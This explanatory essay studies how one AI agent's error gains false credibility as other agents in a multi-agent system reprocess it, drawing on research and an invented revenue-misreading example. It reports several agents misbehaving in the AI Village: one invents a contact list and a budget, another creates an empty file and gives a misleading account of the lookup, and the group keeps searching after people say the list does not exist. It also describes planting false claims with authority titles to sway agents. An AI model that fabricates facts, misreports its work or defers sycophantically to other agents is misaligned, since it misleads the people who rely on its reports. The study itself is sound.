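# The Snowball Effect: How One Agent's Error Gains Coherence and Credibility as Other Agents Reprocess It

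## Agents, handoffs and an example of an error passed along

In a system of several AI agents, the snowball effect is the process by which one agent's mistake comes to look like an established finding as other agents summarise it, calculate with it and explain it. This can happen even if the later agents make no mistakes of their own, because the text they receive is already wrong.

### What an agent reads before it writes

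A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An agent is such a model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as web search or a way to run code, working as one part of a larger system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. Several agents may run on the same model, but they are still separate agents because each running copy has its own context.

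The context is all the text the model reads before it writes. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says this includes the instructions, the tools, any outside data and the message history. The model can draw only on this text and what it retains from training. An agent that receives a summary of a company's accounts, but has no tool for opening the accounts, cannot check the summary against them.

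A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents handoffs as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *j*'s output goes into *i*'s context. The arrows show whose output each agent reads, which may differ from whose orders it follows.

Agents pass information to each other in several forms. One agent may send another a paragraph of free prose or a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that hands over the policy number, the date of the incident and the amount of the claim, each in its own labelled field. An agent may also leave a file for others to find. Often an agent sends a summary. According to Anthropic, an agent doing research for another may work through tens of thousands of tokens and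 return 1,000 to 2,000, so the receiving agent gets the conclusion but little of the material that supports it.

### Why designers divide the work

One reason to divide work among agents is that models recall less accurately from their context as it grows longer, as Anthropic reports. An agent with a short, clean context may therefore do better on a narrow task than one that carries the whole project. Several agents can also search at the same time, each with its own tools and instructions. Sometimes nobody plans the division as a whole. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that departments tend to automate separately and then find that their agents depend on one another. For example, an agent that processes new hires needs the IT department's agent to open accounts and the finance department's agent to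 set up pay.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, though the company was testing its own product. Multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thinks they work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

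In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on matched computing budgets, across 260 configurations. The effect of using a team depended on the task, ranging from a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis that splits easily into parts to a loss of 70.0% on planning in which each step depends on the last. They attribute the teams' disadvantage partly to communication. A single agent keeps everything in one running record, whereas a team loses information when it compresses what it knows into messages.

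### Chain, hub and all-to-all group

In a chain, agents work one after another, each using the output of those before it. In a typical use described in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, one step writes marketing copy and the next translates it. For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found short chains in customer service, where a first agent reads the customer's query and directs it to a specialist agent. The first agent usually passes on the whole original request, so the specialist can still see what the customer wrote.

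Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for models that direct their own work and calls a fixed sequence of steps a "workflow". Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that workflows are open to much the same cascades of errors, so this section uses "agent" for both.

In a hub with workers, a central agent splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Claude's Research feature works this way. A lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back, and then it decides whether it needs more. One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting up the question, while a single agent that searched for one thing after another failed. At the end, the lead agent passes everything to another agent that matches claims to sources, so this hub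 has a short chain attached to it. Anthropic likens passing results through the lead agent to a "game of telephone", and advises having subagents save some kinds of output to a file and send only a reference.

In an all-to-all group, every agent can read what every other agent writes. AI Digest, a non-profit project, runs one such group as a public experiment called the AI Village. Its agents are built on models from several companies. Each has a computer, an email account and a persistent memory, and they all share one group chat. If an arrow is drawn from each agent to every agent that reads its output, the number of arrows grows quickly in such a group. Four agents in a chain, where each reads only the one before it, have three arrows, while four agents in a common chat have twelve.

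None of this is routine in business yet. Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connect agents to each other. The main exception is coding tools that start their own workers. Reid and colleagues describe this as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

### A misread revenue figure

In an invented example, a chain of four agents produces a short report on a company. The company's revenue was $480 million this year, up from $450 million last year, and its operating profit this year was $60 million.

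The retrieval agent opens the accounts but swaps two digits when it copies the revenue, recording it as $840 million. It copies the other two figures correctly. Its message to the next agent contains all three figures but not the accounts.

The analyst agent does the arithmetic correctly. It computes growth as 840 ÷ 450 − 1, or 86.7%, and margin as 60 ÷ 840, or 7.1%.

The writer agent must explain these two percentages. A company whose sales nearly double while it keeps only seven cents of each dollar as operating profit may well be cutting prices or spending heavily to win customers, so the agent writes that the firm is buying market share. A human analyst with the same two numbers could easily write the same sentence. The draft can omit the $840 million, the one false number that a reader could have looked up directly in the accounts.

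The editor agent compares the draft with the analyst's note. The percentages match, the arithmetic is correct, and the explanation fits the numbers. The editor correctly finds the report consistent and approves it.

| Agent | What it passes on | The same step with the true revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Revenue of $840 million | Revenue of $480 million |
| Analyst | Growth 86.7%, margin 7.1% | Growth 6.7%, margin 12.5% |
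| Writer | The firm is buying market share | The firm grew modestly at a higher margin |
| Editor | Consistent, approved | Consistent, approved |

The editor in the last row would give the same verdict whether revenue was $840 million or $480 million, so the approval is not evidence of which figure is right.

Xie and colleagues distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or lack support in the material in the agent's context, including messages from earlier agents. The retrieval agent made both errors, because it had the accounts open when it misstated them. The analyst's percentages are false but faithful, because they follow from the message it received. The same is true of what the writer and the editor produced. A supervisor who tested each agent only for faithfulness to its input would find only the retrieval agent's error, and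 would have to open the accounts to find it.

The two wrong percentages also fit each other because both come from the same false revenue figure. The misreading overstates revenue by a factor of 1.75 (840 ÷ 480), which multiplies the ratio of this year's sales to last year's by 1.75 and divides the margin by 1.75. Any overstatement of revenue, with the other figures unchanged, makes growth look faster and the margin thinner, which is the pattern you would see if a company were buying market share.

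If the retrieval agent had instead misread $480 million as $408 million, the analyst would have calculated a 9.3% fall in sales and a 14.7% margin, and a writer could have explained that the firm was giving up its less profitable customers. To the reader, the growth figure seems to confirm the margin and the explanation seems to confirm both, but all three depend on the same revenue figure. A figure obtained independently of revenue would have provided a test. For instance, the accounts would show operating costs of $420 million, whereas the false revenue in the original example implies $780 million.

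The example assumes that nobody questions an 86.7% jump in sales, and a capable model might. But Reid and colleagues (2025) regard uncritical acceptance of flawed input as typical of these agents. In their own hypothetical example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units. A planning agent then receives the forecast and confirmation that the materials are on their way, and reorganises the factory. Its two inputs agree, but both trace back to the same misread label. A logistics agent books the trucks. The error leads to contracts and overtime shifts, which then look like further evidence of the demand.

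Both of these cases are constructed, but at least one real group of agents has done something similar. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a contact list of 93 people. No such list existed. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that the list was missing. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file from then on treated its existence as proof that the list was real, and the four spent four days searching for it. The claim spread through the shared file system, so no agent had to repeat it in a message. The incident shows that agents can take something as slight as a filename as further evidence, but finding out how often this happens would take experiments on real chains.

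A case counts as the snowball effect when it has all four of the following features.

1. The error starts at one point. One agent, at one step, introduces a false or unsupported claim, such as the revenue of $840 million.

2. Later outputs rely on it. Xie and colleagues call this adoption, and it has two forms: an agent states the claim outright, or it reaches a conclusion that would fall if the claim were taken away. Buying market share is a conclusion of the second kind. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it.

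3. Its form changes. A sum of money becomes two percentages, and the percentages become a sentence about strategy, in which the original number no longer appears.

4. It looks better supported than it did at the start, although no agent has added any evidence. The finished report has two figures, an explanation and an editor's approval behind it, and all of them rest on one reading of the accounts by one agent.

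## How the snowball effect differs from other ways errors grow

Most of the ways a long task can go wrong lack at least one of the four features above. Four other processes are easy to mistake for the snowball effect: separate steps failing by chance, a single model building on its own mistake, an agent giving in to a majority, and a deliberate lie.

### Many steps, many chances to fail

In compounding failure, each extra step in a task is another chance to make a mistake. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each, 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, so about four runs in ten contain at least one mistake.

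*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln *s* ÷ ln *p*. For a success rate of 50%, a model that gets 95% of its steps right can manage about 14 steps, and one that gets 99% right about 69. The paper also assumes that the model never corrects itself, and it offers the calculation only as an illustration.

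The assumption that steps fail independently matters a great deal. If ten steps each fail 5% of the time, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time when they all fail in the same runs, perhaps because they all read the same damaged file, but only 50% of the time when no two fail in the same run. In a chain of agents, failures are often not independent, as when the misread revenue figure made both of the analyst's percentages wrong.

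Even where the assumption holds, the formula only counts failures, so a run in which an editor agent accidentally deletes a paragraph counts the same as one in which a misread number turns into a claim about strategy. Compounding failure therefore doesn't require any of the four features, and the snowball effect requires only one failed step. Making the later agents better at their own jobs raises *p*ⁿ, but it doesn't correct a false figure that they receive and cannot check.

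### A model that defends its first answer

The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), which is about single models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? (There never was.)
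- Given a list of twelve flights, can you get from this city to that one? (You never could.)

A model that answers wrongly has to back up its answer with a specific detail that the researchers could check, such as a factor, a senator's name or a flight.

Both models gave their yes or no in the first token more than 95% of the time. These questions take more steps than a model can do while producing one token, so it will sometimes commit to a wrong answer. The word "No" then stays in the context, and the natural way to continue "No, 9677 is not prime" is with a factorisation. GPT-4 gave 13 × 745, which is 9685.

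ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. In a new session, the researchers then asked each model about the false claims in its explanations, for instance only whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models had usually made claims they could reject when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models staying consistent with the answers they had already given. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its false claims about flights but only 37% of its false factors. Every claim in this second test was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

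Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering and cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and it could recognise 55 of them when asked separately. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) similarly reports that a substantial fraction of hallucinations occur while the model gives real weight to the correct answer, and that this happens more often in larger models.

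Zhang and colleagues' case involves no other agents but otherwise has all four features of the snowball effect. One wrong "No" from the model leads to a factorisation that depends on it, takes a different form and looks like proof. But the model has to invent a new falsehood to defend its answer, while later agents in a chain don't have to.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues studied a related problem they call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more new mistakes when its context contains its own old ones. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a long history, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Accuracy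 at turn 100 fell as that share rose. This happened even with very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct.

They scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total. If a model reaches 50 when the true total is 40, and then adds 7 to get 57, that turn counts as correct. The experiment therefore measures only new mistakes, and an old mistake can carry into every later total without lowering the model's score.

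Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs on more realistic agent tests and estimated that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are rough because the researchers looked for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is often subjective.

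*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tracks what happens to one particular error. Serval had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, process a long list of records and write down at each step how many it had seen. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own past lines so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. An error can therefore last a long time because the model keeps copying from its own history. Unlike an error in the snowball effect, though, the false count never came to look better supported as it was repeated.

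In ordinary prose, one unsupported claim does seem to make another more likely. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. The ratios imply that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model therefore did better in both situations, but its errors were more likely to come in runs. The preprint opens by calling bigger models less reliable, but that description depends on ratios like these. Difficult topics may explain some of the runs, although Chakrabarti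 tried to limit this by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, still have this problem when reading some kinds of text but not others. In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because the system removed their working from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh.

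Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, got a less reassuring result. They showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the very problem the model had to solve, and told it to check each of them first. Most of the models did worse than when they started from nothing. These are the scores on 13 hard problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem:

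| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition mathematics. Across four competitions, a single wrong draft never lowered either model's score by much more than six percentage points, and sometimes did not lower it at all. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better still.

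Both studies include Qwen3 models with reasoning, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. I think the material is the more likely reason.

Sinha and colleagues placed the errors in answers to earlier turns, while Cheng and colleagues supplied a complete wrong solution to the problem at hand. A message between agents is usually closer to the second case. Cheng and colleagues' drafts also came from a pool of three open models, so most of the models tested were given another model's work.

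Studies also disagree about whether reasoning models repair their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that these models recover from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection corrects very few of the errors that build up in these models' reasoning.

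### Giving in to a majority

Conformity means that an agent abandons its own answer because others agree on a different one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model six invented replies attributed to other agents and asked it to answer again. When three of the replies were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models gave up a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%, ranging from 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

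These models could see the question and had already answered it correctly. An agent in a chain often has no earlier answer of its own, because the previous agent's message is its first information on the subject, and one such message is enough to mislead it. The false claim in the experiment also kept the same form, since an answer of "B" was still "B" after the model adopted it.

The models rated their confidence slightly lower when they switched their answer to match a unanimous group than when they switched after seeing a divided one. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these suggest that a model can go along with a claim without treating it as better established.

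The snowball effect is not always easy to distinguish from conformity. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents discussing whether spiders approach people. One agent began with 63% confidence in the right answer. Three rounds later, after the group had kept repeating a plausible but weak explanation, it had 80% confidence in the wrong one. This closely resembles the snowball effect, though it is a single example. The two processes can also reinforce each other, because when several agents copy one mistaken message, the next agent sees a majority that supports it.

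### When someone plants the claim

A deceiver chooses a false claim for its effect, and can also choose where to put it and what to put around it. An accidentally swapped digit tends to leave contradictions, such as operating costs that do not fit the revenue. Someone falsifying the accounts would change the costs as well. But false support can also grow without any intent to deceive. Zhang and colleagues point out that their questions were not designed to mislead.

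A lie does not have to snowball, because it can reach its target in its original words and look convincing from the start. But if honest agents in a chain summarise it and calculate with it, it can develop all four features just as an accidental error can, because later agents see the text but not the motive behind it.

Qu and colleagues gave some of the invented agents titles such as "team leader". Increasing the number of titled agents from one to five made the models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those agents' answer when it was right, and about 28 points more likely when it was wrong. A deceiver could exploit this, because anyone who can write a message into such a system may be able to add a title to it.

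Experiments can blur the distinction because researchers often plant the error. Serval made the count ten too high, so the result shows what happened to that error afterward, but not how often the model would have made it unprompted. Cheng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using wrong solutions that models had actually produced.

### What changes at a handoff

Passing work to a different agent could, in principle, help. When Zhang and colleagues put a false claim to the same model in a new session, the model had no earlier answer to defend and usually rejected the claim. A new agent has the same advantage. But the model could check those claims, either by arithmetic, as with whether 13 divides 9677, or against the list of flights, which the researchers supplied again. The analyst in the revenue example had no such source to consult.

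The new agent also doesn't see any doubts the previous one had. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may be weighing several possibilities but pass on only one, because the next step expects a single answer or one completed field. Later agents may then treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise, as *LProp* (2026) also warns.

Uncertainty can fade quickly even within one model. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about its next token jumps when an unsupported claim begins, then falls by half in less than one token. But a single model can still go back to the accounts it opened, or to its own note that the scan was hard to read, as long as they remain in its context. When it passes on only a field marked "revenue", the next agent can't tell a guessed number from one that was read without difficulty.

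## Why the next agent accepts the error

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues wrote that agents accept flawed input uncritically, whereas a human colleague might do a quick sanity check and question a dubious figure. They cited no study for this contrast, although much of the snowball effect depends on agents accepting what they receive. If the second agent in a chain reliably objected to false claims, few would reach the third.

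The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues lists conditions that make these failures more likely: agents hand over work in free text, no agent compares the result with the user's original request, several agents run on the same model, and models tend to go along with an apparent consensus. It also cites a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The low correction rate doesn't show why the errors survived. The later agents may not have been told to look for errors, or may have had no way to recognise them, and these problems need different fixes.

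### The task and the role

An agent usually receives another agent's output as material to work on. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They are discussing permissions, where one agent gets another to do something the first is not allowed to do, but an agent can accept a false figure in the same way.

A task can also be worded as if its input were correct. An agent told to explain why revenue grew by 86.7% is not asked to check whether it grew. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are less likely to correct false claims when they appear in routine task requests. Its test prompts include a request to explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion, and another to analyse the effects of a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which never happened.

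*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests how wording affects whether one small model, Minerva-7B, goes along with a falsehood. The experiment put a false version of each of 25 facts into five differently worded prompts, all of which asked the same question and invited the model to correct mistakes. The model went along with 3 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt openly stated them as premises, and with 18 when the prompt merely presupposed them. Since the facts were the same, the model must have been able to reject most of these falsehoods. A larger model might do better, but instructions between agents often presuppose a claim, because they ask the next agent to work on it and seldom to judge it.

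An agent may accept an error even when asked to review it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Trivedi in which models reviewed a forensic examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on an unsupported assumption that Windows 10 stops updating last-access times by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the technical knowledge to object.

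An agent's role may also not include checking. The editor in the revenue example did its job correctly, but nobody had told it to compare the analyst's note with the accounts. Reid and colleagues expect agents to reinforce one another's errors more often when no agent has the role of critic and agents have no way to challenge a claim.

Free text adds to the problem because it can hide missing information. In an invented example from the 2026 framework, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot fills in a form instead, the departure airport is visibly blank, so the booking agent stops and asks. But a form is much better at exposing missing information than wrong information. A "revenue" field will accept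 either $480 million or $840 million unless someone has added a check on the number.

### What the agent is able to check

The analyst in the revenue example had no accounts to consult, so better instructions would not have helped it. At best, it could have noticed that 86.7% is a lot of growth for one year.

Reid and colleagues suggest plausibility checks of this kind for their misread sales chart. The procurement agent could flag a tenfold jump over past orders, and the logistics agent could compare the planned shipments with the factory's known output. Both checks need data that the forecast does not contain, so the designer has to supply it. Errors of an ordinary size would still pass both checks. For example, the alternative misreading of $408 million implied a fall in sales that many companies have in a bad year.

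Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots. In another hypothetical example from the 2025 report, five fraud-detection agents derive from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that this model misclassifies, and all five agents let the transactions through. The system then reports high confidence because the agents agree, even though agreement among agents with the same blind spot is weak evidence.

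Becker and colleagues tested whether a model is easier to mislead with text it wrote itself. They had Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS each write false passages, then gave all three sets to every model. Llama-3.3's passages did the least harm to all three models, including Llama-3.3 itself. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS were not especially vulnerable to their own passages. Llama-3.3 was usually the hardest to mislead, but it lost some of that advantage on its own passages. A test with paraphrases ruled out a preference for its own wording.

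So familiar text does not seem to explain much of the acceptance. The experiment has less bearing on blind spots, because the researchers asked the models for falsehoods. A model may recognise a false statement it wrote on request and still miss the kind of mistake it makes unprompted.

### How often models object unprompted

Several benchmarks measure premise critique, which means pointing out a flaw in a request. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they generally had low rates of pointing out flaws without being asked. The rates were much higher with an explicit instruction to check for errors, reaching 73.2% for GPT-4.1, 74.2% for o4-mini and 77.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports the same gap in programming, where models tended to write code for a faulty specification unless the prompt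 told them to examine it first.

Newer models still miss many flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on requests for recommendations. On average, they detected 51.5% of the flawed premises without being told to look, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, detected 60.0%. Most of the difficulty lay in noticing a flaw. Once a model had noticed one, it could usually say where it was and choose a sensible way to respond.

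These results only partly support the 2025 claim, because a model that catches about half of all flawed premises is at least somewhat critical. If three later agents each had an independent 51.5% chance of catching an error, all three would miss it only about 11% of the time (0.485³).

But agents in a chain are unlikely to have independent chances to catch an error. They may run on the same model, and the later ones may never see the original figure. The benchmarks also need flaws that a model has some way of detecting, or there would be nothing to score. But the analyst could not have known from general business knowledge that this company's revenue was $480 million.

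### Misinformed agents in a debate

Becker and colleagues studied agents that receive false material but don't intend to deceive anyone. They collected 1,142 questions of three kinds: fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense, short scenarios that call for a moral judgement, and factual questions that take several steps to answer. For each question, Llama-3.3 wrote a false statement pointing towards a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, clickbait and propaganda, for a total of 10,278 passages. Three open models, Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, then answered the questions with and without a passage, which the prompt described only as extra information.

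A single agent gave 12 to 43 more wrong answers per hundred questions after reading a relevant false passage. Irrelevant passages and filler text typically added no more than 6, so the harm came mainly from the false content rather than the extra text. Style had a modest effect, changing the odds of a wrong answer by at most about a third compared with the plain false statement.

The researchers then set up debates among three agents, varying whether one, two or all three had read the same false passage. The agents spoke in a fixed order for several turns. In one version they voted at the end, and in the other, called consensus, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer.

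A debate can look robust simply because the uninformed agents (those without a passage) outnumber the misinformed one. To measure the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues also took the majority of three answers that the same model gave separately, without discussion. They included the passage in the prompt for as many of these answers as there were agents with the passage in the debate.

| Misinformed agents, out of three | Accuracy of debate compared with separate answers |
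|---|---|
| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One | Never significantly better, and 0.07 to 0.12 worse on moral questions when the agents voted |
| Two or three | Up to 0.24 better with voting and 0.29 with consensus for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, but mixed results for Llama-3.3 |

With one misinformed agent, a majority vote over separate answers was at least as accurate as debate, and debate gave that agent a chance to persuade a peer. Discussion helped when most of the agents had read the false passage, but it did not fully restore accuracy. When all three had read it, accuracy after debate was 0.16 to 0.45 lower than that of a single agent that had read nothing.

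Becker and colleagues measured how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent held the other's answer one turn later. It switched to the misinformed agent's answer no more often than to an uninformed peer's, partly because uninformed agents that disagreed were usually right.

The misinformed agent differed from uninformed agents in how often it disagreed. It disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent, so it had many more chances to change a peer's answer. It accounted for 0.17 to 0.53 answer switches per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an uninformed agent.

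Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This is probably because each agent's prompt includes the current draft of the solution and an instruction to improve it or say why it disagrees. Two peers can revise the first speaker's draft before the turn ends, while the next turn begins from the last speaker's draft. In a chain, each agent that hands off its work is in the last speaker's position, because the next agent starts from what it wrote.

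A debate differs from a chain in most other respects. Every debater sees the original question, can try to answer it from its own knowledge, reads what two peers think and has several turns to reconsider. An agent in a chain may see only one message, and it has no uninformed majority to outvote the error. A single agent's loss is therefore probably a better guide to what happens at a handoff than any debate result.

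Even the single-agent figures may not apply to accidental errors, because Llama-3.3 wrote these passages to mislead. For the debates, the researchers also kept only passages that GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS both judged to support a wrong answer. On the moral questions, the selected passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for the full set. An ordinary slip, such as two swapped digits, might be easier to notice than a deliberately false statement, or harder if nothing in the surrounding text reveals it.

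### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One was a sentence warning every agent that the extra information might be wrong and telling it to check the information against its own knowledge and the task before relying on it. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 with voting and 0.28 with consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 in a few combinations where the other two agents were not already deciding the result.

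Under voting, the warning did not measurably change accuracy when the passage was true or absent. The changes ranged from −0.06 to +0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The one-sentence warning could not have given the models new knowledge about the question, so the gain suggests that they had accepted some claims they were able to doubt.

The other remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate before the vote. It listed every claim that the question did not support and rated each as plausible or doubtful. Its report changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.07 for Llama-3.3 and 0.08 for GLM-4.7.

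Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. The verifier's instructions may have been a problem too. The verifier had to list every claim from outside the question, so true background knowledge could be listed beside the false passage. It also had no source to consult beyond the model's built-in knowledge.

### When accepting the input is reasonable

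Most of what agents pass to each other is presumably true, and an agent that disputed everything would get little done. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly argues that many benchmarks in false-premise research contain far more false premises than people's real questions do, and that researchers often ignore how their methods perform on ordinary questions. Weak checking can make a model worse at answering questions in general.

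*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, under a standard prompt, the model in its main experiment explicitly contested none of the false premises. When instructed to point out false assumptions, the model contested 74% of them, but it also contested 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, contested 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its objections did not help distinguish between them.

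Suppose 5% of the claims passed between agents are false. At the main experiment's rates, an agent that received 1,000 claims would object to 37 of the 50 false ones and about 540 of the 950 true ones. Only about one in sixteen objections would be justified, so whoever handled them would soon stop reading them.

The paper got better results by using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to decide when the model should check a premise. With the probe, Qwen2.5-7B objected to 41% of false premises and 16% of sound questions. If 5% of claims were false, about one objection in eight would be justified.

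The warning that Becker and colleagues used had a much smaller downside than this, perhaps because it concerned one named source of information and the agents still had to answer the question. They could set the passage aside and use their own knowledge. An analyst that doubted the revenue figure, however, would have no other figure to use, so it could at most pass on its doubt.

Accepting what others report can also help a group. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a computer game contest in which agents announced which games they were beating. Others copied their choices and scored higher than they would have alone. In the debates, true information also spread more easily than false information on the common-sense questions. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage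 produced 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three.

Whether to accept a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how often claims are false. Suppose a claim is false with probability *p*, accepting a false claim costs *L*, and a check that always finds the truth costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *L*. If opening the accounts costs $1 and a wrong revenue figure costs $1,000, opening them is worthwhile even when only one figure in 500 is wrong. In a chain, *L* grows with every later step that uses the figure, while the cost of checking it at the first handoff stays the same. An agent instructed to get its own arithmetic right will not account for those later costs.

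An agent's average reliability can also be a poor guide to a particular claim. Reid and colleagues describe models' abilities as "spiky", meaning that a model can analyse market trends very well and still misread a simple bar chart. An agent that trusted such a model because of its record would usually be right, but it would also accept the model's misreadings of charts. And if every agent trusts the one before it, passing the first agent's claims down the chain doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

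### The contact list in the AI Village

The AI Village's missing contact list is an example of misplaced trust among agents. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created the empty file because it took o3's request to look up the list as an instruction to make one. Like the prompts that misled Minerva-7B, the request was based on a false premise. Sonnet also had no real list to check it against.

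Besides the list, o3 invented a budget for hiring a venue, and Sonnet was already negotiating with one by email when it found out that the place cost $7,500. AI Digest describes the other agents as "prone to taking things at face value" and then recording these new "facts" in their memory, where they would read them again later. Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and found the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk.

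Tekofsky attributes the spread of the false belief to sycophantic agreement and says it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. Sycophancy may well have played a part, but the wording of the request and the notes in memory may have too, and we cannot separate their effects from one episode. The spread did not require a shared base model, since the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

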